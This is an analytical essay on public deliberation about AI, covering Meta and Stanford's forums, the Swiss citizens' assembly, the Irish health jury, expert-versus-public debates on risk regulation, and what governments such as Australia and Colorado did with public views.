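In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the forum most changed participants' views on whether chatbots should use past conversations. After deliberating, participants were less willing to allow this in secret and more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete the history. Among Americans, the gap in support between the two approaches grew from 24 points to 44. Some of that growth also appeared in the control group, but after subtracting the control group's changes, the two average ratings still moved apart by about 1.1 points on the ten-point scale.

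As the distrust explanation predicts, people became more particular about the terms for handing over their data, but not generally more or less willing to do so.

Part of the American shift came from people making up their minds. The share who answered "don't know" about the version with safeguards fell from 11% to 3%. Among those who gave an opinion, support rose from 75% to 80%, about half the rise in the table.

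Safeguards didn't make every use acceptable. In every country, only about 37% agreed that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships, and more people opposed this than supported it. Around three quarters wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. It seems more likely that these people think romance is for humans than that they distrust Meta and object to what the company could learn from chatbot romance.

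The views of informed people in different countries also moved apart, which suggests that information was not leading everyone towards the same answer. Spaniards became more favourable to human-like chatbots, from 4.8 to 5.6 on the scale, while Germans became less favourable, from 5.2 to 4.8.

### Later polls

Meta and Stanford's second forum on generative AI, held in October 2024, was about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The control group had about 1,000 people. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, participants in several countries became much more convinced of AI's benefits. Of the 19 proposals, they preferred those that let users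 actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than relying on a default setting or a single request for permission.

In 2023, more Germans, Spaniards and Americans agreed after deliberating that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots. This result reversed in 2024, when agreement with a similar statement about AI fell. The countries and some of the briefing material were different, so the way opinion shifts after deliberation may depend on both.

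The best evidence for the deficit model comes from Norway. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll, with a control group, on using AI to help make serious government decisions: where to settle refugees, how to get people off welfare and into work, and whom to release on parole. Participants were more supportive of AI in these decisions after learning about these uses.

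The Norwegian result doesn't show that facts alone changed people's minds, because participants also talked to one another and questioned experts, and no third group received the reading material without the discussion. Participants may also have learned something reassuring about their government, such as who would check the decisions, in which case their trust would have changed along with their knowledge.

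In the United States, an October 2025 poll covered similar uses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, with control groups of 273 and 67. The law covers systems that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems. This agenda bears much more directly on the distrust explanation than Meta's did, because it included who should be held responsible for a bad decision. But a percentage based on 52 Coloradans has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the state sample could reveal only large differences.

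The following month, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to these riskier uses if agents had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

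An approval step protects people from both greedy companies and honest mistakes. If an AI agent is about to send someone's rent to the wrong account, she needs to be able to stop it even if she trusts the bank completely. So this result is good evidence that people's acceptance is conditional, but weaker evidence that distrust is the reason.

### Briefing people without a discussion

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a cheaper method. It briefs people online on a proposal, shows them strong arguments on both sides, asks how convincing each argument is, and then asks for a decision, with no discussion among participants. Experts from each side of the debate review the text beforehand.

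The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults from July and August 2025. One proposal would require AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such regulation convincing, including that too much caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. At least 36% must have found arguments on both sides convincing, so many who favoured regulation had accepted that it has downsides. In the end, 79% supported the tests and 78% supported government audits of systems already in use.

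In February 2024, the Program for Public Consultation ran an earlier survey of 3,610 registered voters, one of the few exercises of this kind to raise extinction. It told respondents that some experts fear AI systems could become uncontrollable, that others call this fear unrealistic, and that more than half of AI experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. It then described a treaty under which an international agency would inspect large AI projects. 77% of respondents supported the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

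That 5% is almost certainly the AI Impacts figure, which may depend heavily on how the question was formatted. Someone who had instead read that superforecasters estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 might have been less supportive of a treaty.

The Maryland surveys didn't measure opinions before the briefing and had no unbriefed control group, so they can't show that the briefing changed anyone's mind. The respondents also came from opt-in panels. The surveys do show that support for regulation doesn't collapse when people hear the best arguments against it, contrary to a common suspicion about polls on regulation.

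Overall support for the government tests hardly changed, at 81% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But it rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats. Between the two surveys, a Republican president had taken over the government that would run the tests, so we should expect this pattern if support depends on whether people trust whoever runs the tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier survey covered registered voters and the later one covered all adults.

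### The Swiss assembly and the Irish jury

Organisers wrote the proposals in the polls and surveys so far. Members of a citizens' assembly write their own, so its results show more about what people think matters.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people whose addresses the national statistics office had drawn at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers then chose 40 by a weighted lottery so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics.

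The members met in November 2025. On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained how AI developed, how it works and what resources it needs, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. More experts spoke on the second day, including Salathé again and a speaker from the organisation CH++. The members grouped their concerns into eight clusters, cut these to five issues, and on the last day wrote four proposals for each issue.

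The citizens wanted a federal office for AI, long-term research funding, and an independent body to check whether AI products follow ethical rules. They proposed a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and retraining for the workers. They also wanted authors to be able to refuse the use of their work by AI, a label to certify things made by humans, and a task force of officials, police and independent experts to fight cybercrime. Their least predictable proposal was more money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance, so that people keep meeting in person.

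The Irish jury considered a narrower subject, AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that 24 people met between September and December 2024 at the invitation of IPPOSI, a platform for patient groups, scientists and industry. Their 25 recommendations rest on the principle that AI "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them".

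The jury wanted a regulator with the legal power to license AI in health care, set standards and punish breaches. It also wanted a separate commissioner to explain to the public how hospitals use AI and to handle patients' complaints. It said hospitals should have plans for when an AI system fails. The jury called the technology a "defining opportunity for Ireland", and its demands did not come from hostility to it.

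Both groups accepted AI on condition that a public body oversees it. For the Swiss, this fits the earlier questionnaire, in which 42% of the 734 respondents trusted the Swiss authorities to develop and use AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. The assembly gave most of the oversight to the state, whereas a group that only wanted rules might have accepted an industry code.

### What citizens and specialists each leave out

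The Swiss proposals deal directly with only two of the five risks that the Delphi panel of specialists judged most severe: cyberattacks and false information. None of the 20 proposals is about AI systems that deceive people or escape control, or about companies racing each other. The Swiss members did touch on these subjects in their preamble, where they summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They wrote that AI may be developing too fast for politics and asked for limits on how far AI systems can decide things by themselves.

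The assembly devoted one of its issues to work and none to uncontrolled AI, even though the Swiss are concerned about both. In the questionnaire, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were that concerned about jobs. When respondents chose priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of the choices, while preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9%.

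Perhaps the 40 members cared about different things from the 734, but proposals reflect what people think can be done as well as what they fear. A Swiss citizen writing a proposal can imagine what a retraining fund would do, and may have no idea what her government could do about a laboratory in California.

The specialists' ranking also has gaps, because its severity scale did not cover friendship or lost skills. After hearing from experts on the first two days, the Swiss members chose five issues, one of which was dependency and human contact. The 39 members who completed an exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before.

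Jobs and human connection were still central to what the members wrote, even after they had learned more and warmed to the technology. This counts against the deficit model, because if the public's worries about these subjects came from ignorance, they should have faded.

### Who pays and who sets the question

Much of the evidence comes from events that technology companies helped organise, and Meta is involved in three of the largest. Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta set up its forums to collect public views on questions about its own products. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the 2025 forum on agents, and all of these companies have an interest in the public accepting agents with an approval button.

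The organisers reply that outsiders check the material. An advisory committee vetted the briefings in 2023. For the 2025 forum, the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics in India, and some of them also answered participants' questions. After criticism of the earlier events, Meta and Stanford promised to publish more about how Meta uses the results, report back to participants, and let independent researchers analyse the data, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

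Company money probably doesn't explain why participants become more positive about AI. NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* states that the Research Council of Norway funded the Norwegian poll, which also found growing support. The Swiss assembly had no company behind it either. The Swiss also deliberated without using AI, so the shift can't have come from participants being impressed by the AI-assisted software that ran other discussions.

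When a company funds a deliberation, its influence on the questions matters more than any bias its money introduces into the answers. Meta asked participants how chatbots should behave, but not whether it should build them or how fast. Nearly two thirds of Americans now think AI is developing too quickly, and participants who held that view had no proposal reflecting it to vote for.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* gives a practical reason for joining a forum with companies. Agents are already in use, so somebody is deciding these questions whether or not anyone consults the public. That is a good reason to ask about safeguards now. It doesn't explain why no company forum has also asked about the pace of development or the risk of catastrophe, even though the Maryland survey needed only a few paragraphs to ask 3,610 people about extinction.

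Universities have interests too. The EPFL AI Center organised and hosted the Swiss assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main expert. One of the resulting proposals is lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. The organisers say that a separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the process, and that members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. However, members were better placed to notice a speaker pushing them towards a conclusion than a subject that no speaker raised.

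Arnesen, who led the Norwegian poll, recommends balanced material and a diverse set of experts. Organisers could also test how much the choice of experts matters by assigning one panel to half of the small groups and a different panel to the rest. If groups briefed by people who work on catastrophic risk wrote very different proposals from groups briefed by people who work on discrimination, we would know that informed opinion depends partly on who does the briefing.

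It is also hard to find out what persuades people in a discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three large Stanford events, aims to link features of the discussion to changes in opinion. But the transcripts of one of the three, Meta's 2023 forum, could not be clearly matched to the survey questions, so the study examines only the overall changes in opinion for that event.

### Who turns up

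Only about one in forty of the people EPFL wrote to was willing to attend. These volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The lottery corrected the first difference and a little of the second, but it could not correct for the volunteers' interest in spending two weekends on AI. Larger events have the same problem. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that 271 of the 570 people in the deliberating and control groups of an Indian poll completed the final survey.

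Some deliberations aren't designed to mirror the public. Participedia describes one in Taiwan on AI in which most participants had a professional background in new technology. Their background made the discussion more focused, but its conclusions can't show what laypeople would think if they knew more.

The usual defence of small groups is that they deliberate better, even though fewer people take part. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists what good deliberation needs, including relevant information, a roughly equal chance to speak, and concern for the common good over personal advantage. It notes that these conditions have been difficult to meet on a large scale. That seems a fair defence of the Irish jury, whose 24 members could work through a subject for months.

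### Which prediction fares best

The distrust explanation best predicts these results. Safeguards produced the largest shifts in Meta's forum, made people open to riskier uses of agents, and dominated the proposals in Switzerland and Ireland. But deliberation mostly strengthened an existing demand for safeguards. Before the Swiss assembly met, 70% of those surveyed wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly, and 90% wanted AI systems to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

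This success also doesn't show that distrust causes the gap between the public and experts. American experts distrust companies and the government almost as much as the public does, and many of them would probably ask for the same safeguards. Chang and colleagues compared their participants with controls, not with AI experts, so we can't tell whether the participants ended up closer to expert opinion on consent or further from it.

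The evidence supports the deficit model more than its critics might expect. People who learn about AI tend to become more favourable to it, at events with different funders and subjects. The effect is modest where we can measure it, and it seems to be a change in people's views of AI in general or of particular uses they hadn't understood.

The values explanation has the most support on questions about human relationships. Participants in Meta's forum still rejected chatbot romance after deliberating, even for informed users, and Swiss participants wanted to fund theatre groups. Worries about work also persisted after deliberation in Switzerland, though they may reflect a forecast about jobs as much as a value.

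The disagreement about disasters remains almost untested. None of these deliberative polls gave participants the experts' forecasts of how capable AI will become, or of how likely it is to kill large numbers of people, and then measured their views again. If the deficit model is right, participants in such a poll should become more afraid of a catastrophe.

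## Whether public threat models should shape policy

If participants in a deliberative poll on AI catastrophe heard all the evidence and still disagreed with the experts, a government would have to decide whose view to act on. No survey can settle that, because it is a question about who ought to decide.

People argued about this long before chatbots, mostly over toxic waste and nuclear power. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, calls the two sides technocrats, who want regulators to follow the evidence, and populists, who want them to follow citizens.

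### The argument for putting experts first

The best-known argument for letting experts set safety priorities comes from Stephen Breyer, a judge who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994. He says that the public misjudges which risks are large and that politicians respond to the public, so limited safety money goes to the wrong places. He thinks experts know better where it would save lives.

Zubler (1994), reviewing Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, describes Breyer's example of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. The soil was already clean enough for a child to eat safely on 70 days a year, and a further $9.3 million of cleanup raised that to 245 days. But the site was a swamp where no child was likely to eat the dirt. Breyer also compared a fire protection rule for aircraft cabins, which cost about $100,000 per life saved, with a hazardous waste rule that cost $4.2 billion per life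 saved. At the aircraft rule's cost per life, $9.3 million would save about 93 people.

The money probably would not have gone to aircraft, though. According to an article from the D.C. Bar, one party in the court case over the dump resisted the demands of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If the EPA had dropped those demands, that party would probably have kept the money. The dump is also weak evidence against the public, because Breyer himself blames it on regulators who pursue one goal so zealously that they lose sight of the cost.

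Sunstein has better evidence, from a comparison the EPA made in the late 1980s between its experts' views and the public's. Four of the public's top five health worries were radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites, and the experts rated none of these a high concern. The experts rated radon gas and indoor air pollution highly, but the public ranked them last. The EPA noticed that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list.

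Experts can also catch harms that the public would miss. Breyer describes a sewage rule meant to save one life every five years. The rule would have encouraged people to burn the waste, causing two extra cancer deaths every year, or ten for each life saved.

Breyer worried that a frightened public would make governments overspend on tiny risks. But with AI, a government that followed the experts would do more to prevent a major disaster, because experts think one is more likely than the American public does. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that people judge risks by the examples they can recall, which can lead to too little action as well as too much. This could lead to too little action on AI, because nobody can recall an AI catastrophe.

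### Which experts?

Breyer's argument also assumes that experts know where the danger is, which is much less clear for AI than for radon. AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about extinction risk after months of debate, and AI researchers are divided over whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable. A government that wanted to follow the experts would therefore have to choose which ones to follow.

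In a review of Sunstein's *Risk and Reason*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette adds that experts judge risks poorly when they lack records of how often something happens. She says the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that experts who have to guess at probabilities make errors as serious as laypeople's. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are guesses of this kind, although superforecasters' good record on other questions shows that some people guess better than others.

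Many AI experts also work for AI companies. Sunstein reports a similar problem among toxicologists, with those employed by industry far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. He thinks this matters less than it seems to, because all the toxicologists' views were much closer to one another's than to the public's. Pew similarly found that AI experts in both companies and universities were far more positive about AI than the public. But university researchers also make a living from AI, so their agreement with industry isn't independent confirmation.

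Breyer's solution was a small, prestigious group of career civil servants, protected from political pressure, who would set priorities across agencies. Senator Joseph Biden called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist". Williams, in his review of the book, quotes a joke that Breyer would hand most problems to a room full of people as smart as himself. According to Zubler, Breyer replies that such a group would help democracy by replacing many scattered decisions with a few that Congress and the public could understand.

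This is a reasonable answer to the charge of elitism, and it would keep company employees out of the decision. It is harder to see how the group would earn trust. Breyer's model was the American military, which he thought the public trusted because it succeeded. If the group took expensive precautions against an AI catastrophe and none happened, nobody could easily tell whether they had worked or had never been needed.

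### The argument from consent

Shrader-Frechette's objection to technocrats would apply even if their estimates were perfect. She argues that people may risk their own health by not exercising, but a factory has no right to poison its neighbours merely because its pollution kills fewer people than lack of exercise does. Doctors need a patient's free and informed consent even for treatment meant to help them. People should have at least as strong a right to consent when someone else imposes the risk and takes most of the benefit. AI seems to fit this argument, since the specialists in the Delphi study thought the affected public was highly vulnerable to most AI risks but had little responsibility for them.

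Consent has to mean something like a fair collective decision in which everyone had a say, because if every exposed person had to agree, one objector could stop any power station, motorway or chatbot. People who were outvoted would still face risks they had rejected.

Refusing a technology can also harm people. Experts on the LEAP forecasting panel expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill far fewer people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. The patients who would die because of slower progress haven't consented to a delay. Shrader-Frechette would probably answer that failing to help people is different from harming them, a distinction she accuses Sunstein of ignoring. The distinction is plausible, but it is less useful for defending a ban on AI research, because a government that imposes a ban is acting rather than only failing to help.

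Sunstein also doubts that risks divide neatly into voluntary and involuntary ones. He prefers to ask whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. Someone can easily give up a chatbot, but avoiding an employer's screening software may mean giving up a job, and nobody can opt out of an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid. On this view, people have the strongest claim to a say over large, shared dangers. They also know least about these dangers, so an ordinary opinion poll can't establish their consent if consent has to be informed.

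### Acceptability and what laypeople know

Another argument for public authority is that technical facts don't determine how much risk is acceptable. That depends on what people value, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of what a society should value. This seems right, but it supports following opinion polls only if people's answers reflect their values.

Sunstein describes parents in New York who demanded that schools remove asbestos, though experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed schools for weeks, the parents turned against it. Their values presumably hadn't changed, but they had noticed the disruption. Even after reading that regulation could hurt innovation, most Americans still supported testing AI systems before use, but they had only read about this drawback and hadn't had to live with it.

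An apparent difference in values can also be a difference in beliefs about the facts. Slovic concluded from his studies of risk that experts and the public each have a kind of rationality that deserves respect, since the public considers factors such as dread and control that experts leave out. Sunstein replies that people ranked smoking ninth out of 90 hazards and marijuana 85th. Smoking is about as voluntary as using marijuana, so people probably ranked them differently because they think smoking kills far more users. If so, better information could change some rankings that seem to express values.

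Laypeople can also know facts that experts miss, as the Cumbrian farmers knew that fenced-in hill sheep lose condition. This is a strong reason to consult them, though less so to let them decide. For example, an expert agency could ask benefit claimants what happens after a computer error and still make the final decision itself.

### Letting experts estimate and the public decide

A compromise is to have experts estimate what is likely to happen and the public decide what is acceptable. Sunstein and Shrader-Frechette are both closer to this position than their disagreement suggests. Sunstein wants governments to respond to people's values but not to their errors. Shrader-Frechette wants both expert analysis and public deliberation, and defends cost-benefit analysis as necessary but not sufficient.

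James Fishkin, the political scientist behind deliberative polling, illustrates the division with gene drives, which could wipe out the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Experts can estimate how many lives this would save and how it might affect animals that eat mosquitoes, but whether it is worth doing also depends on values. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin argues that experts who don't consult the public on that question must get their values from somewhere, and asks why everyone else should have to live with those values.

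In his view, cost-benefit analysis doesn't avoid the problem, because it approximates utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total or average welfare. Someone who cares most about the worst-off could look at the same numbers and choose differently. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) similarly argues that expert cost-benefit analysis conceals a choice between rival cultural outlooks. The paper concedes that this concealment may be the best defence of the method, since it keeps a divisive argument out of the law.

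Critics object that experts can't produce estimates of AI risk without making value judgments of their own. If a minister asks how likely an AI catastrophe is, for example, the answer depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe.

| What counts as a catastrophe | By | Experts' estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
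| Cyberattacks or weapons that cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21% | Saeri and colleagues |
| AI directly kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid progress) | Forecasting Research Institute |

The thresholds equate deaths with money at very different rates. If losing $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death is equivalent to $100,000, but if it is as bad as 50 deaths, each is equivalent to $2 billion. Neither research team meant to put a price on life, but a minister who used both thresholds would be relying on values of life that differ by a factor of 20,000, the kind of inconsistency Breyer complained about.

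The public could reduce this problem by choosing the definition before the experts start estimating, but experts would still have to make other judgments, including how to report uncertainty. Shrader-Frechette wants analysts to report their uncertainty instead of a single best estimate, because the range can be enormous. She cites a review of radiation estimates for a planned nuclear waste site in Nevada, which found the estimates uncertain by a factor of at least 100 million. She stresses that the true doses could be that much higher, though presumably they could also be lower. An analyst who reports the middle of such a range will give a government very different advice from one who reports the top, and the choice between them is not purely technical.

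Dividing the work between the public and experts is still useful if the public chooses which harms to count and experts publish the full range of their estimates. It stops being useful when experts choose both which harms to count and which estimates to publish, and present the result as fact.

### Can a deliberating group speak for everyone else?

This division of work requires a way to find out what an informed public would want. Fishkin claims that a deliberative poll can show what the public would think under good conditions, because the participants start out resembling the public and then become well informed.

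Sunstein's work suggests that one risk of deliberation is that groups tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Fishkin tries to limit this by using balanced briefings, trained moderators and confidential questionnaires instead of a group verdict.

Fishkin also insists on a sample large enough to compare with the population, and considers citizens' juries of about 25 people far too small. By that standard, neither the Irish jury of 24 nor the Swiss assembly of 40 could represent its country. If 24 of 40 members back a proposal, the margin of error is about 15 points, so we couldn't be confident that most equally informed citizens would agree. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, add that few of the people invited accept, and that the lists used to draw the sample can be biased.

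In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) says Fishkin's claim doesn't justify giving such groups power, even if the sampling is perfect. She argues that if a group deserves power because it is well informed, real experts usually deserve it more. And if it deserves power because its members are like the rest of us, deliberation undermines that reason, since the members now know and believe things that the rest of us don't.

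She also argues that outsiders have no reason to assume they would have joined the majority, since some members heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. People who trust Oxfam on poverty can't also trust a business lobby that recommends the reverse, and they don't know in advance which of the two the group's majority will resemble. If they accept its decision anyway, they are deferring blindly.

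Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, replies that people can look at why opinions changed. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for privatising pensions fell from 69% to 29% once participants understood that they would carry the investment risk themselves. The government had to act, and Fishkin asks why it should have followed the uninformed majority instead of the informed one.

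The Japanese figures give outsiders more reason to defer than Lafont allows. At least 40 of every 69 supporters must have changed their minds, so a typical supporter who stayed at home would have had at least a 58% chance of doing the same if she had taken part. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, says deference stops being blind once someone has some reason to expect the decision to match what she would have chosen on reflection. By that definition, a typical supporter of privatisation wouldn't be deferring blindly, but a wealthy investor who enjoys risk might be, because she knows she isn't typical.

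The same calculation gives a weaker result for AI. In Meta's 2023 forum, American support for letting chatbots secretly use past conversations fell from 44% to 34%. This shows only that at least 23% of the supporters changed their minds, and some of them would have done so without the forum. A supporter who didn't attend therefore has little reason to think the forum would have persuaded her.

Lafont's deeper reply is that being right isn't enough to justify a law. In science we can ignore people whose views have been disproved, but a law coerces everyone, including people who are wrong about it. The majority therefore owes them reasons that address their actual concerns. Only then can they come to obey the law because they agree with it. This seems a good objection to letting 500 people write AI law, but not to letting them advise. Lafont would let minorities use such a group's results to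 challenge the majority and reopen a debate. *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?* (Ballangé, 2024) similarly argues that these groups should earn trust through transparent, well-justified reasoning rather than random selection.

Fishkin agrees that deliberative polls are only second best. His ideal is Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay all voters to deliberate in groups of about 500, or in small groups online with automated moderators. If nearly everyone took part, hardly anyone would have to defer to strangers. The plan would be expensive, and AI might change so fast that voters would need to deliberate again before the country had acted on the results. Lafont (2025), in *Deliberative Polling*, calls ordinary deliberative polls promising but still considers the gap between participants and everyone else their most serious fault.

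### People in other countries

Even a perfect national deliberation would leave out most of the people whom AI could harm. Fishkin notes that engineered mosquitoes could fly across borders, and a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes control could spread much faster. If people exposed to a risk should have a say in it, it is hard to see why only those in the country where a company has its offices should get one.

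Political theorists disagree about whether everyone affected by a decision should have a say, or only those subject to it. Someone in Kenya may suffer from an American decision about AI without being subject to American law. Lafont thinks those subject to a decision should have a say, but argues that this needn't limit democracy to single states.

A report by the group Connected by Data, which The Living Library summarises, offers five ways to consult the world's citizens about AI. An independent global assembly could deliberate on AI, or citizens could review the work of AI summits and scientific reports. Organisers could also run a series of dialogues around the world, use technology to collect views on a large scale, or add AI to the agenda of deliberations on other subjects.

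A global assembly would include people whom no national process consults. If 100 members reflected the world's population, about four would be American and about 35 would come from India and China. But no world government could carry out the assembly's recommendations, so it could only advise the few countries and companies that build the most powerful systems. An assembly that reviewed summits might have more influence, since the officials who could act on its advice would already be there, but its members would be limited to the summit's agenda.

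### Legitimacy and acceptance

A decision's popularity doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Parliament might hold a fair, well-informed debate and pass an AI law that most people resent. A company might win users' approval by consulting them on minor questions while it settles the important ones in private.

Arguments for listening to the public have different aims. Sunstein wants regulators to take account of public fears partly because regulation works badly without public confidence, even when the lack of confidence isn't fully rational. That is a reason to seek public acceptance, which a government could gain through better communication alone. Shrader-Frechette's argument from consent is about legitimacy, which reassurance can't provide if people have no real say.

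Consulting people doesn't reliably produce acceptance either. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) note in *Scaling Up?* that it is unclear whether deliberative groups make the wider public see decisions as more legitimate, partly because earlier studies ignored the damage that could follow when governments reject a group's recommendations.

Communications of the ACM suggests that for companies, public opinion may come down to whether people like and use their products. That would be a poor test of legitimacy. Someone who fears a cyberattack gains no protection by giving up a chatbot, so continuing to use it doesn't mean she has agreed to the risk.

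## What governments and companies have done with public views

Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, and several states have passed AI laws, though not necessarily because the public wanted them. Legislators also hear from companies, unions, civil rights groups and researchers, and they sometimes agree with the public for reasons of their own.

### Four degrees of uptake

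A government collects public views when it opens a comment portal, holds a town hall or pays for a deliberative poll. It answers them when it publishes what people asked for, what it will do about each request and why. It adopts them when a law or rule matches what people wanted, and it does so because of the public if the law or rule would have been different had people wanted something else. The same distinctions apply to companies and their products.

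A government can reach one degree of response to public views without reaching the others. For example, a minister may adopt a popular policy without replying to the people who asked for it, or reply to all of them without changing policy.

Public views had an effect only if a government or company adopted a proposal because of them, and this is the hardest degree to establish. Suppose a citizens' assembly makes 20 recommendations and the government carries out ten. If it would have carried out nine of those anyway, the assembly changed one policy. Nobody can observe what the government would have done without the assembly, so we have to rely on indirect evidence. The best is an official document that traces a change to a particular suggestion, or a decision-maker who changes course soon after the public speaks.

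### Calls for comment in three countries

The most common way to collect views is to publish a document and invite comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such exercises on AI. Australia asked about responsible AI in 2023. Colombia asked about a national AI roadmap in early 2024, and a few weeks later the United States asked about AI models that anyone can download. Australia received 510 submissions (roughly one for every 50,000 people), the United States 326 (one for every million) and Colombia 73 (one for every 700,000).

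Who took part in these consultations matters more than how many did. Aaronson and Moreno criticize all three governments because less than 1% of each country's population took part, but 1% of Australians would have meant about 260,000 submissions, far more than a department could read carefully. Academics sent 42 of Colombia's 73 responses, and only one came from someone classed simply as an individual. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, but they had to find a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and then face nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. A random sample of 1,000 adults would have been a much better guide to public opinion, though a worse source of detailed suggestions.

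Colombia's ministry left itself little time to respond to comments on its draft roadmap. It released the draft two days before the consultation opened, took comments for nine days, and published the final version six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. This may be true, since a team can read 73 responses in six days. But the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark what had changed, so nobody outside the ministry can check whether the comments were used.

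The American agency acknowledged the comments in its July 2024 report but did not show what difference they made. It advised the government not to restrict downloadable models for the time being. This was broadly in line with the views of many of the anonymous commenters, who had argued strongly for open systems. But Meta, which releases such models, wanted the same thing, and the comments of a few hundred people are unlikely to have decided the matter.

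Australia did more. It held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, and in January 2024 it published a response that set out people's concerns and matched them to actions. One action was a temporary expert group to help design "guardrails", or safety requirements, for AI. The response cited submissions from an anonymous member of the public, the software company Salesforce and the Insurance Council of Australia, among others.

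Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems too harsh on Australia, which answered the public and set up an expert group as a result. This was a modest step, though, because it mostly postponed the decision. The group's term ended in September 2024, and in December 2025 the government dropped the idea of mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan and relied on existing laws.

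### What happened to Colorado's AI law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Organisations using these systems would have had to take steps against discrimination, write a risk management policy, assess each system's impact and tell people when a system was used in a decision about them. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes these duties, which never took effect.

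Technology companies objected from the start, and the legislature set up a task force to find improvements. Its 26 members met between August 2024 and January 2025 and heard from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and from public interest groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Consumer Reports. The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists consensus only on "relatively minor" changes. The members firmly disagreed about whether companies should keep a legal duty to prevent discrimination, whether people should be able to appeal, and whether small businesses should be exempt.

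A bill to amend the law failed that spring. In August, Governor Jared Polis called a special session, where two rival bills failed over a disagreement about who should be liable when a system discriminates. Legislators instead delayed the law until June 2026.

In October 2025 Polis convened a closed-door working group of business, education, consumer and civil rights representatives. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that its members agreed unanimously on a replacement in March 2026. But KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) quotes Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, as saying there were "many caveats to their 'yes' votes".

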